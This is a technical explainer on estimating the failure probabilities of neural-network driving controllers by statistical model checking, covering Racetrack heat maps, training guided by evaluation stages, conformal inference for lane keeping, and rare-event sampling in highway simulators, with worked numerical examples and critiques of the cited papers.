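The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each update takes the action with the best average value, and the program stops when the values hardly change. This method, called value iteration, must go through every combination of position and velocity, and Barto-big already has millions of them. Klauck points out that standard value iteration gives no guarantee of how close its result is to the exact value, although it is usually very close in practice.

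The earlier example illustrates the comparison. The car is at (5, 10) with velocity (1, 0), and the wall cell at (9, 10) is the only danger. The best driver starts to leave the row immediately. A network that speeds up first and then makes the best possible choices crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2³, which is 16.2%. The first term covers a successful acceleration, after which the car faces the 20% risk at (7, 10). The second covers a failed one, after which the car is at (6, 10) and still has three attempts to leave the row.

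| Chance that an acceleration fails | Crash probability if the network speeds up | Lowest possible crash probability | Part due to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.2% | 0.16% | 16 points |
| 50% | 31.3% | 6.25% | 25 points |

On the more slippery road, the lowest possible crash risk is 39 times as high, and retraining cannot reduce it. The remaining 25 percentage points of risk come from a bad decision that another network could avoid.

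Gros and colleagues made the same comparison across all of Barto-big in the stress test from the first section, where 50% of accelerations fail instead of the 20% in training. Even the best possible driver could not be certain of reaching the goal under these conditions, but the network did much worse than that driver away from the goal line, so the conditions alone do not explain its failures. They suggest that the analysts could either relax the test or reject the network and ask for retraining.

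The best driver has an advantage in this test because mcsta calculates its actions for a road with 50% failures. The network was trained only on the better road, and its inputs don't include how slippery the road is. The gap therefore measures the loss from using this particular network on the worse road. A network trained at 50% failures might close some of the gap.

For the training level of 20%, Gros and colleagues show only the network's results, not the best possible ones. The map for 50% still gives a lower bound on the best possible results at 20%, because a driver at 20% can reproduce the conditions at 50%. If it carries out only 62.5% of its intended accelerations and keeps its velocity the rest of the time, an intended acceleration takes effect with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%.

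Klauck observed that in a small area near the start line of Barto-big, the network's chance of reaching the goal rises from below 25% to between 25% and 50% when accelerations fail 50% of the time instead of 20%. She explains that the failed accelerations carry the car out of the area where the network has learned to stop or to circle. The best possible driver at a 50% failure rate does at least as well as the network at that rate, and the best possible driver at 20% does at least as well as the best at 50%. So the network was already driving badly in this area at 20%, the rate for which Gros and colleagues had trained it, and the slippery road cannot be the reason.

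Hartmanns and Klauck later extended the Racetrack experiments in *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*. They added a third way to find a driver, in which a program samples many possible strategies.

### Reading a map of separate estimates

The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. Barto-big has 30 × 33 = 990 cells. If the car could start from all of them, the study would make 990 estimates for each property, each with up to a 5% chance of being off by more than one percentage point. The expected number of such errors is then at most 49.5, and somewhat less because the car cannot start inside a wall. The actual number can be higher than this average. If every estimate had an error probability of exactly 5% and the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7, so 60 errors on one map would not be unusual. Under the same assumptions,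 the chance that all 990 estimates were within one point would be 0.95⁹⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²².

Most of these errors would be small. If the estimates follow a normal curve and have just the required precision, the chance that any of the 990 is off by more than two percentage points is about 9%. The errors would also be scattered over the map, because the runs from one cell do not affect those from another. The chance that five particular neighbouring cells are all off by more than one point is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. A patch of cells from which the car rarely reaches the goal therefore reflects a real weakness of the network.

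Single cells need more caution, especially if the engineer picks them after looking at the map. The highest estimated crash probability is more likely than the others to be too high, so new runs from that cell will tend to give a lower value. For a guarantee that covers all cells at once, the engineer can divide δ among them, as in the first section.

At the safe end of the scale, the colours on Klauck's crash maps also show finer differences than the estimates can support. The maps have separate colours for probabilities below 0.2%, from 0.2% to 1%, and from 1% to 3%. With an error bound of one percentage point, a cell with an estimate of 0.1% could have a true crash probability of 1.1%, which belongs two colours higher. Showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 runs without a crash. The colours for 10%, 25% and 50%, which are the ones that matter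 for the findings above, are much further apart than the error bound.

All these figures assume that the 95% confidence holds for each cell. The number of runs differed between cells, which shows that modes set it based on the results. As explained in the previous section, the stated confidence is then correct only if the stopping rule accounts for this.

### Cars that start at speed

A race normally begins with the car at rest on the start line, so the estimate for a cell there covers the whole drive, including every speed the car reaches on the way. The estimate for a cell in the middle of the track describes a car that starts there at rest. During a race, a car would pass through this cell at speed, and its risk could be very different.

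Klauck describes a visualisation program, TraceVis, that displays results for other starting velocities. In one example, the car starts just before the last curve of Barto-small. The network reaches the goal with high probability for most starting velocities, but for two of them it usually cuts the corner and crashes, although neither velocity points straight at the wall. In another, the car starts between two walls, moving left, away from the goal. The safest choice would be to brake to a stop and then drive to the goal. The network instead accelerates hard to the right, into a curve that just misses the opposite wall if every acceleration works. In the run that Klauck shows, some accelerations fail and the car crashes. The standard heat maps cannot reveal either fault because they include only cars that start at rest.

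The program also helped the researchers find an error in the simulation. Cars that started at speed straight towards a wall did not always crash, and the researchers traced this to a wrong initial value in the JANI model. Klauck writes that they introduced the mistake when they modified the model to export data for TraceVis, so it does not cast doubt on the earlier heat maps. A mistake in the model can go unnoticed in a large number of runs. In this case, more runs from rest would have made the estimates more precise without revealing the error.

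### How the game differs from real driving

Gros and colleagues say that Racetrack only remotely resembles autonomous driving, and they list the differences. Racetrack has only one vehicle and no speed limits or other traffic rules, and it ignores fuel consumption. The car knows its exact position and speed without having to sense anything. Weather and road conditions stay the same during a run. Space, time and speed are divided into coarse steps. All these differences are part of the model error described in the first section.

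Some of Racetrack's simplifications are easier to remove than others. Klauck describes later versions of the game with fuel consumption, different engines, and surfaces such as ice, sand and tarmac. These add variables to the state but leave the method unchanged.

Perception is harder to account for, because Racetrack always gives the network exact distances, whereas a real car's perception system can miss an obstacle or misjudge a distance. Klauck argues that Racetrack already works at the right level of abstraction, because many self-driving systems first use separate networks to reduce a camera image to the relevant objects and their positions, and then decide what to do from this summary. A network that makes this decision has inputs much like those in Racetrack. To check a network that steers directly from images, Gros and colleagues would need an additional component that generates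 the camera image for each state of the model, which they leave to future work.

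## The cost of checking Racetrack drivers and the use of the results in training

A heat map of a Racetrack driver needs a separate estimate for every cell of the track. The time needed to compute it depends on how long one run takes, how many runs each estimate needs and how many cells the map has. Gros and colleagues measured all three in their 2022 paper. They also found faults that had not shown up in the usual measures of training progress, and in later work they used such checks to decide where to train a network next.

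### Why half-trained drivers cost the most to check

The network was called once per step. Each call took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, and setting up the network took at most 6. Gros and colleagues describe this overhead as negligible, but 10,000 runs of 30 steps each would require 300,000 calls, which would take one processor between 5 and 20 minutes. The runs are independent, so an engineer can divide them among several processors.

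The number of runs depends on how well the network drives. Each run counts as 1 if the car reaches the goal and as 0 if it does not. If p is the probability of reaching the goal, the variance of this result is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. For 95% confidence, the normal curve gives a rough number of runs:

n ≈ 1.96² p(1 − p) / ε²

| Probability of reaching the goal | p(1 − p) | Runs for ε = 0.01 |
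|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | about 380 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 3,460 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 9,600 |

This formula is too optimistic near 0 and 1, but it explains the pattern that Gros and colleagues found on Barto-big. They saved a network every 5,000 training episodes, up to 25,000, and checked each one. A network with little training nearly always crashes and a well-trained one nearly always arrives, so both were quick to check, while the networks in between took longest. The researchers call this an easy-hard-easy pattern and also saw it on finer versions of the map.

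Checking time also varies within a single map. On a version with nine times as many cells, Gros and colleagues compared a good network with a bad one. Near the start line, the bad network hardly ever reached the goal and was much faster to check than the good one. In the first curve, where it sometimes got through and sometimes crashed, it was much slower to check.

A network's average result therefore doesn't reliably predict how many runs are needed to check it. If a network reaches the goal 99% of the time from half of the cells and 1% of the time from the rest, its average is 50%, but each cell needs only about 380 runs. A network that succeeds half the time from every cell has the same average but needs 25 times as many runs per cell. This may be why networks that earned half of the best reward took about as much effort to check as good ones, though the effort varied more among the half-reward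 networks.

The hand-written controller from the previous section needed more runs than the network because it takes more risks and its results vary more. Gros and colleagues warn against generalizing from this, since it concerns one particular controller. They left out a driver that accelerates at random, which has less than a 10% chance of reaching the goal unless it starts right next to it. This low success rate may also explain why strategy sampling, the third method Hartmanns and Klauck compare, is a hard way to find a good driver on a large map, since a strategy with randomly chosen actions will rarely reach the goal even once.

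### The cost of finer maps

Gros and colleagues tested the method on larger problems by dividing each cell of Barto-big into N × N smaller cells. At N = 5, the 30-by-33 grid becomes 150 by 165, and the number of states, counting every possible velocity, reaches almost 150 million. They trained five networks for each N so that one unusually good or bad network would not determine the result.

The average number of runs per cell barely grew with N, as expected from the formula, which contains p but not the number of states. The differences between the five networks were larger than any trend with N. The time per cell grew linearly with N, because a car needs more steps to cross a finer grid. Sampling also needs little memory, because it stores only the car's current state, while value iteration stores a value for each of the 150 million states.

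The time needed for a complete heat map grows much faster, because the number of cells grows with N². If the time per cell is proportional to N, the total time is proportional to N³, and the map at N = 5 takes 125 times as long as the original. The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or 18 years on one processor. Gros and colleagues used five virtual machines with eight processors each. If the figure counts hours on single processors, these machines needed at least 165 days.

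Klauck describes the method as lightweight, which is true of a single estimate. A heat map at N = 5 needs 24,750 estimates, one for each cell, and shows where the failures begin. An engineer who only wants to know how often the car fails from a random cell can draw a new starting cell for every run, and 9,701 runs are then enough for a Racetrack map of any size.

### Faults that the learning curve hid

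Engineers usually track training with a learning curve, which plots the average return (the discounted sum of rewards) against the number of episodes. On Barto-big, the return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes and was highest at the end. Gros and colleagues checked the networks from both points. The later network reached the goal more often overall, but in an area near the start of the track, its chance of reaching the goal had fallen below 25%. An engineer who had only the learning curve would not see this drop and would choose the later network.

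An average can hide such a change. If the chance of success falls from 80% to 20% in 5% of the cells and rises by four percentage points in all the others, the overall average rises by 0.8 percentage points. Discounting makes the loss harder to see, because the area is far from the goal. Reaching the goal after 60 steps is worth 55 points, while reaching it after 10 steps is worth 91. Success from the start of the track therefore adds less to the return than success from near the end, although every race begins at the start.

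This comparison covers two stages of training on one map, so it cannot show how often a higher return comes with a new weak area. An experiment with a different kind of check suggests that the problem is not limited to Racetrack. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) tracked a "safe rate", which measures how well a network satisfies a set of safety properties over chosen ranges of inputs. For a robot learning to navigate without a map, the safe rate dropped late in training, when the success rate suggested that the robot had solved the task. In CartPole, a simpler task, the safe rate followed the reward.

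Gros and colleagues also compared networks trained from random starting cells with networks trained only from the start line. In one training run from the start line, the network received no positive reward until the car first reached the goal, after about 17,000 episodes. With random starts, some episodes began close to the goal, so the network got its first positive reward soon after training began.

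The difference was most striking on Ring, where the network that trained from the start line first succeeded on the bottom route of the two. It then kept to that route and never learned to drive in the top part of the map. The learning curves do not show this, and their final values are not comparable, because cars that start at random cells are closer to the goal on average and so lose less of their reward to discounting.

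Whether the gap on Ring is a fault depends on the operating region. A car that always begins at the start line and takes the bottom route may never enter the top part. The gap matters if the car can also start in the top part, or if a series of failed accelerations can carry it there.

### Training where the checks find weaknesses

The obvious response to a weak area is to train more in it. Gros and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, automated this by interrupting the training at regular intervals to check the current network. On Racetrack, the procedure works as follows:

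1. The network trains for 10,000 episodes from random cells.
2. The program pauses the training and estimates how well the network drives from each cell, starting at rest. The result E is between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). It can be the probability of reaching the goal, or the average return converted to this scale.
3. The network trains for another 10,000 episodes, with more weight on the cells where E is low.
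4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has done ten evaluations, for a total of 110,000 episodes.

The researchers tried two ways of adding weight in step 3. One changes where the episodes start. If all cells were equally likely at first, cell i now has the probability

P(start in i) = (1 − Eᵢ + 0.2) / Σⱼ (1 − Eⱼ + 0.2)

For three cells with E = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the numerators are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, so the cells get 14%, 33% and 52% of the episodes. The added 0.2 keeps the network practising in cells where it already drives well. An earlier version of the method did not have this term, and the researchers found that adding it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

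The other way changes which experiences the network learns from. Deep Q-learning stores every step of driving in a memory called the replay buffer and updates the network with random samples from it. The program gives each stored step a weight of 1 − E + 0.2, where E is the value for the cell where the episode began, so steps from episodes with a difficult start are sampled more often.

Both methods let an engineer use the probability of reaching the goal to decide where the network gets more practice. The network still learns from the usual rewards and penalties, because the goal probability works badly as a reward. If only arrival earns a reward, a network on a large map gets no useful signal until it happens to reach the goal.

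The checks during training can be less precise than a final check, because an error only misdirects some of the training. The researchers used an error bound of 0.05 during training and 0.01 for the final goal probabilities. By the formula above, the larger bound requires one twenty-fifth as many runs.

### What the extra training achieved

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares the method with standard deep Q-learning and three other algorithms. The first is a version of deep Q-learning that more often replays steps with large prediction errors. The second, dueling deep Q-learning, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The third, advantage actor-critic, trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them.

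The tests used Barto-big and two new maps, River and Maze, which the researchers designed to have difficult areas, including dead ends where the car must first drive away from the goal. They also used MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks, in which the network had to get past six randomly moving obstacles.

When the average return guided the extra training of deep Q-learning on Racetrack, the variance of the return between starting cells fell by up to about 40%. The drop was clearest on Maze. The average return rose slightly, so the variance did not fall just because the best cells got worse. On River, the researchers also counted how often the network trained in each cell. Standard deep Q-learning trained fairly evenly across cells, while the guided version concentrated on the difficult areas.

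When the probability of reaching the goal guided the extra training, that probability changed as follows:

| Algorithm and task | Average over all starts | Difficult areas |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, Maze and River | Higher | Higher, mostly by more than the average |
| Deep Q-learning, Barto-big | No gain | Not measured |
| Dueling deep Q-learning, Maze | About the same | Clearly higher |
| Actor-critic, Barto-big | Clearly higher | Not measured |
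| Actor-critic, River | About the same | Not measured |
| Deep Q-learning, MiniGrid | Higher | Higher, by more than the average |
| Dueling deep Q-learning, MiniGrid | Slightly lower with changed starts, higher with changed replay | Higher, especially with changed replay |

Most of the gains are in the difficult areas, where the method is meant to produce them. Even with the extra training, the actor-critic networks drove much worse than the others and could not find the goal from most positions in Maze.

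The comparison gave every algorithm the same number of training episodes, but the new method also used the runs from its evaluations. For a network that reaches the goal 90% of the time, achieving an error bound of 0.05 takes about 138 runs per cell. On a map with 500 open cells, ten evaluations need 690,000 runs, more than six times the number of training episodes. Each of these runs takes less computation than a training episode because the network does not change, but a standard algorithm given the same total computing time might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also trained each network several times and reported the best result, so an engineer who trains only once may see a smaller gain.

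Like the heat maps, the method tests only Racetrack cars that start at rest. It would not add training for a fault that appears only at certain starting speeds, like the cut corner found with TraceVis, unless the engineer added starting states with those speeds.

Mazouni and colleagues describe MoGym, a toolbox for training and checking neural networks. It works with formal models like the one for Racetrack, so a network can learn under the same rules that the checker later applies.

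### Unavoidable risks and a single starting point

Evaluation stages need many possible starting states, and they can waste training on places where even the best driver would often fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses both weaknesses with a method called RARE.

RARE saves some of the states the car passes through and starts later training episodes from them. It selects states that are unlike earlier ones or in which the network's value estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. Training can therefore repeat a difficult curve many times without the car having to drive there from the start line. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, or a second controller that can drive the car back to it.

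To avoid wasted training, RARE estimates the regret, which is the difference between the best achievable result from a state and the network's current result. Suppose the network reaches the goal 30% of the time from state A and 60% from state B, while the best possible driver would manage 35% from A and 95% from B. The weights from evaluation stages are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so A receives 60% of the extra training even though it has almost no room for improvement. If regret replaces 1 − E in the weights, they become 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B, and B receives 69% of the training.

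The best achievable result is unknown, so the program estimates it using the best result from earlier evaluations of nearby states. If there are none, the estimate is set as if the car could always reach the goal. Estimates based on earlier results can be too low. If every earlier version of the network failed in an area where a good driver would succeed, the area appears impossible to drive and gets little extra training.

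On one example map, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.50 with standard deep Q-learning, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE. Go-Explore is an older method that also restarts from saved states, but it more often picks those it has visited least. RARE also did better than the standard algorithms on two larger maps, but about the same on a version of River. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles and a door, neither version of deep Q-learning found the goal. Go-Explore found it, but RARE did clearly better.

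The averages leave out every network that never reached the goal. If half of an algorithm's training attempts failed and the rest produced networks that succeeded 70% of the time, the reported average would be 70% instead of 35%. The published averages therefore don't measure how reliably each algorithm produces a network that can reach the goal.

It is also unclear how much further RARE could reduce the failure rate, because 25% or 50% of accelerations fail on these maps and even a perfect driver would sometimes crash. The three main maps have at most 299,008 states each, far fewer than Barto-big, for which mcsta had already calculated the best possible results. Running the same calculation on them would show how close RARE comes to the best possible driver and whether its regret estimates were right.

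In his bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on simulated robots whose positions and controls vary continuously. He added it to two widely used learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, and had to modify the simulator, Safety Gymnasium, so that it could restore saved states. In a task called Circle, RARE often raised the average probability of survival or made the results less variable. The benefit was clearest with the simulator's original rewards and depended on the robot, the task and how well the standard algorithm already performed. Results for a second task, Goal, were preliminary.

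Other recent work makes such checks available for more simulators. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues provide statistical model checking through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning programs and simulated tasks, so an engineer can check a network in the simulator used to train it without first writing a formal model. *On the road again safely* (2025) uses statistical model checking in a tool called Stark to analyse how robust the behaviour of controllers on a simulated highway is to disturbances. It separately discusses how engineers can use Stark to validate controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

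## Lane keeping and highway driving in traffic simulators

Racetrack has a single car on a grid, so Gros and colleagues could estimate the failure probability for every cell and compare it with the lowest achievable. In simulators for lane keeping and highway driving, positions and speeds vary continuously, and the car may have to react to other drivers. Researchers therefore can't list every state, and they don't know how well the best possible controller would perform. Instead, they have compared a network with the controller it is meant to replace, predicted its results for starting points they did not simulate, and estimated how often it crashes in random traffic.

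### A network that imitates an existing controller

Many lane-keeping systems use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller predicts the car's motion over a short horizon and solves an optimisation problem to choose the steering angle. This takes a lot of computation in real time, so engineers train neural networks to imitate the controller's choices. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a car steered by such a network returns to the lane centre as quickly as one steered by the MPC controller.

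They used a Simulink model of a car that travels at 15 metres per second on a road without other traffic. Each run starts with a random offset of up to one metre, a random heading up to 45 degrees away from the lane, and random values for the sideways speed, the rate of turn and the last steering angle. The researchers measured the time until the offset y first falls below a limit γ. Two controllers conform with tolerance c if, at every time τ, the shares of cars that have reached this point differ by less than c:

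| Pr_network( ◇[0,τ](|y| < γ) ) − Pr_MPC( ◇[0,τ](|y| < γ) ) | < c for all τ ≥ 0

There are infinitely many such conditions, one for every τ, but a single number is enough to check them all. For each controller, the probability that the car reaches the centre within time τ, plotted against τ, is the cumulative distribution of the arrival time. The largest vertical gap between the two controllers' curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, D, and the controllers conform if D is below c. If 70% of the cars with MPC reach the centre within two seconds but only 40% of those with the network do, D is at least 0.30.

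The program simulates both cars, calculates the observed distance D̂ from n runs with each controller, and repeats this with more runs until

2 exp(−2x²) ≤ δ, where x = |D̂ − c| √(n/2)

For δ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues report these verdicts for two sizes of network:

| Tolerance c | 30 neurons per layer | 45 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Does not conform, 43 runs | Conforms, about 10,000 runs |
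| 0.25 | Does not conform, 25 runs | Does not conform, about 950 runs |
| 0.10 | Does not conform, 18 runs | Does not conform, about 210 runs |
| 0.05 | Does not conform, 16 runs | Does not conform, about 130 runs |

The slowest of these checks took 9.6 seconds on a laptop. Wang and colleagues also compared four network sizes directly and reported distances of 0.98 for 30 neurons per layer, 0.31 for 45 and for 60, and 0.35 for 300. An engineer who wants the smallest adequate network would choose 45, because the distance falls sharply between 30 and 45 neurons and does not improve with more. The team suggests that the largest network has overfitted, but the evidence is weak if the distances come from the same data as the published curves, which use 200 runs per controller. The sampling error of D̂ can then reach about 0.14 at 95% confidence, far more than the 0.04 difference between 0.31 and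 0.35.

The stopping rule has the same weakness as the mountain car rule, and the proof of its confidence level makes the same mistake about repeated checks. The verdicts are more reliable than this flawed proof would suggest, because the reported run counts match a rule with exp(−2x) in place of exp(−2x²), which requires more evidence before stopping. At δ = 0.01, the correct formula gives each check under that rule an error probability of about 1.6 in a million. Even if the program checked after each of 10,000 runs, these probabilities would add up to at most about 1.6%.

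The conclusion that a large enough network can replace the MPC controller is harder to accept. The 45-neuron network passed only at a tolerance of 0.40, and in the longest test its distance, D, was 0.36. This means that at some moment the share of cars back near the centre differed by 36 percentage points between the two controllers. D does not show which controller is faster or by how much, so a designer also needs the difference in seconds. If every car took 2.0 seconds with MPC and 2.1 seconds with the network, D would be 1, although a tenth of a second might not matter.

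The formula is also weaker than "settling time", the paper's term for this measurement, suggests. A car that crosses the lane centre at a steep angle meets the requirement as it crosses, even if it then leaves the lane on the other side. Requiring the car to reach the centre and stay there for five seconds would exclude this case.

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares conventional and learned controllers in eight Simulink systems, including lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and automatic parking. The models with learned controllers had on average 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections. These figures indicate how complicated a model is to analyse. An engineer would still have to simulate both versions to learn which leaves its lane more often.

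### Predicting the result from an untested start

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, divide the starting states into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. This shows an engineer where the car has to start for the network to work, which a distance between two distributions does not. They train a second, much simpler model to predict the robustness value of a run from its starting state. This surrogate model takes very little computation to evaluate, but its predictions can be wrong, so they use conformal inference to calculate a safety margin from its errors on fresh runs.

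Take the requirement that the car stays within 0.025 metres of the lane centre after the first two seconds. The robustness value is then 0.025 minus the largest offset after that time. With 18 simulated runs from one region of starting states, and a guarantee of 80%, the procedure is as follows:

1. The program fits the surrogate to nine of the runs.
2. It compares the surrogate's predictions with the true values for the other nine, the calibration runs. Suppose the errors, in order of size, are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.004, 0.005, 0.006 and 0.015.
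3. It multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8 and takes the eighth smallest error, 0.006, as the margin d.
4. It searches the region for the surrogate's lowest prediction. If this is 0.010, the lower limit is 0.010 − 0.006 = 0.004. The limit is above zero, so the program labels the region safe.
5. If the lowest prediction is 0.004, the lower limit is −0.002. Unless the upper limit is also negative, the program divides the region and starts again with new runs in each part.

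The guarantee holds because a new random start comes from the same distribution as the nine calibration runs, so its error is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and so no larger than d. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. With K calibration runs and an allowed failure share of ε, the margin is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution. A bad surrogate widens the margin and leaves more regions unknown.

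Fan and colleagues applied this to a lane-keeping network that MATLAB's reinforcement learning toolbox supplies, trained by deep Q-learning like the Racetrack drivers. The starting offset ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 metres and the starting heading error from −0.2 to 0.2 radians. They used 100 runs per region and a guarantee of 95%:

| Requirement over 15 seconds | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
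| Heading error always below 0.4 radians | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Offset below 0.025 metres from the second second on | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% |

The percentages are shares of the area of starting states. They are not failure rates, because the program also labelled a region unsafe if it was too small to divide further and contained even one failed run. Fan and colleagues propose that designers use such maps to choose initial conditions, or to decide when a supervising controller may rely on the network. For instance, a car could switch on lane keeping only once it was inside the safe region.

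The same paper maps the starting states from which a mountain car fails. The method of dividing the area that took the least computation ended with 364 regions. Each division split a region into four, so the program must have examined 485 regions in all, using 48,500 runs if each region received 100 new ones.

The 95% in these results is a weaker guarantee than the confidence levels in earlier sections. Those sections bound the failure rate and separately state the confidence in that bound, whereas the conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. Of the 100 runs per region, 50 are for calibration, and the margin is the 49th smallest of their 50 errors. This margin covers fewer than 95% of new runs in about 28% of calibrations, although average coverage is above 95%. Lindemann and colleagues point out that conformal prediction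 can also give guarantees that hold for the particular calibration data. For example, an engineer who uses the largest of 59 errors as the margin can claim 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Observing 59 runs without a failure supports the same claim about failures, so the surrogate doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for that claim, but it does add a limit on how closely the car approaches a failure.

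Selecting regions after seeing the results weakens the guarantee further, because regions whose margin is small by chance are the most likely to be labeled safe. For a region chosen in advance, there is at most a 5% chance that the program labels it safe and a new run from it then fails. If the program would label the region safe in only half of all calibrations, the probability of failure given that label could be as high as 10%.

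The paper also claims that the method gives the required guarantee with any number of runs. For a 95% guarantee, this is only trivially true with fewer than 19 calibration runs, because the rank the rule requires does not exist and the margin is infinite. In a study of an artificial pancreas, Fan and colleagues used ten runs per region and still reported safe regions at 95%, which the rule does not allow.

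### Learning to generate dangerous traffic

On a highway, the result of a run depends on other drivers as well as on the starting position. For *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues built a photorealistic simulation of a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five other cars, and used it to test two learned drivers. One relies mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The other is a network that turns camera images and lidar readings directly into steering and speed commands.

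The researchers trained networks to drive the other cars, using public video recordings of traffic on the same road. One network drives, and a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recorded human driving. The less the second network can distinguish them, the more reward the first receives. The researchers trained several such drivers and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in their last layer. Each run draws new weights from this distribution, and also new starting positions, directions and speeds. A run fails if the smallest time to collision is at or below a threshold γ. The time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide if they kept their present speed and direction.

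Failures at the thresholds of interest occur in roughly one to ten of 100,000 runs, so O'Kelly and colleagues use importance sampling, with the likelihood weights from the first section. To find a good sampling distribution, they use the cross-entropy method:

1. The program draws a batch of runs from the current sampling distribution, which at first is the ordinary traffic model.
2. It selects the most dangerous 1% of the batch, the runs with the shortest times to collision.
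3. It gives each selected run its likelihood weight.
4. It moves the sampling distribution towards the weighted average of the selected runs, so that such runs become more frequent.
5. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the distribution that produced the most dangerous batch and draws fresh runs from it for the estimate.

The search can begin before any run has failed, because step 2 selects the most dangerous runs in a batch, and these indicate which direction to search in even if none of them failed. The researchers limited how far the distribution could move, partly to keep the other drivers realistic. Under the learned distribution, the other cars tended to box in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

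These are the estimates at the lowest threshold for each driver, with standard errors:

| Driver and threshold | Method | Runs in the estimate | Failures per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Plain counting | 1,300,000 | 1.24 ± 0.31 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Plain counting | 100,000 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | Cross-entropy | 50,000 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
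| Camera, 0.22 s | Plain counting | 50,000 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |

The caption above the figures for the driver with a camera names the other driver, but the text attributes the figures to the driver with the camera. O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain counting with the same number of runs, and that the simulator runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. Combining these gains, they estimate an overall gain over real driving of 10 to 300 times the number of processors.

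The comparison with plain counting leaves out the runs used to learn where to sample. For the lidar driver, learning took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the estimate itself. If the engineer had used all 600,000 runs for plain counting, the standard error would be about 0.45 failures per 100,000, half that of the cross-entropy method. The camera driver needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. Even with all 70,000 runs included, the weighted estimate has about 40% of the variance that plain counting would have at that failure rate. Needing fewer runs matters here because simulations with the camera take about 15 times as long.

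The weighted estimates may also be too low. At a threshold of 0.24 seconds, the cross-entropy method gives 19.0 ± 3.1 failures of the camera driver per 100,000 runs and plain counting gives 43.2 ± 9.0, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. For the lidar driver at 0.19 seconds, the weighted estimate is again 2.5 standard errors below the count from 1.3 million runs. A sampler that rarely produces one type of failure usually underestimates both the failure probability and the standard error, because it calculates both from the runs it generated. Chance could also explain the differences. An engineer can check for the problem by comparing the two methods at a less extreme threshold, where plain counting finds enough failures.

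The estimated probability differs from the probability of a crash because it depends on how the program measures danger. The program calculates the time to collision from the centre of the tested car and stops the run when the bodies touch. Side-swipes bring the centres closer together than front or rear collisions do, so they account for most of the dangerous events at small thresholds.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

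Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a highway driver-assistance system from Comma AI that people already used on public roads. OpenPilot uses neural networks for perception and model predictive control to plan the car's path. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars and varying weather. Each run lasted at most ten seconds and failed if the time to collision dropped below 0.1 seconds.

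Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. In an example with 1,000 runs, in which the program discards half each time, it works like this:

1. The program simulates 1,000 runs from the traffic model and sorts them by their smallest time to collision.
2. It discards the safer half. The time to collision at the cut becomes the first level, which by construction half of all runs fall below.
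3. It fills the 500 empty places with copies of the remaining runs and makes random changes to each copy, such as a different starting speed or heavier rain. It accepts changes at a rate that keeps the copies distributed as in the traffic model, and rejects any that would lift a run back above the level.
4. It sorts the runs again, finds a lower level and repeats until the level reaches 0.1 seconds.
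5. It multiplies the shares. After 13 halvings, and a last step in which 82% of the runs are below 0.1 seconds, the estimate is 0.5¹³ × 0.82, or one in 10,000.

With one change per copy in each round, this takes about 7,500 runs. Plain counting with 7,500 runs would find 0.75 failures on average, too few for a useful estimate. If the copies were independent of their originals, splitting would give a relative standard error of about 11%. But copies resemble their originals, and splitting may never find a type of failure that none of the early runs came near.

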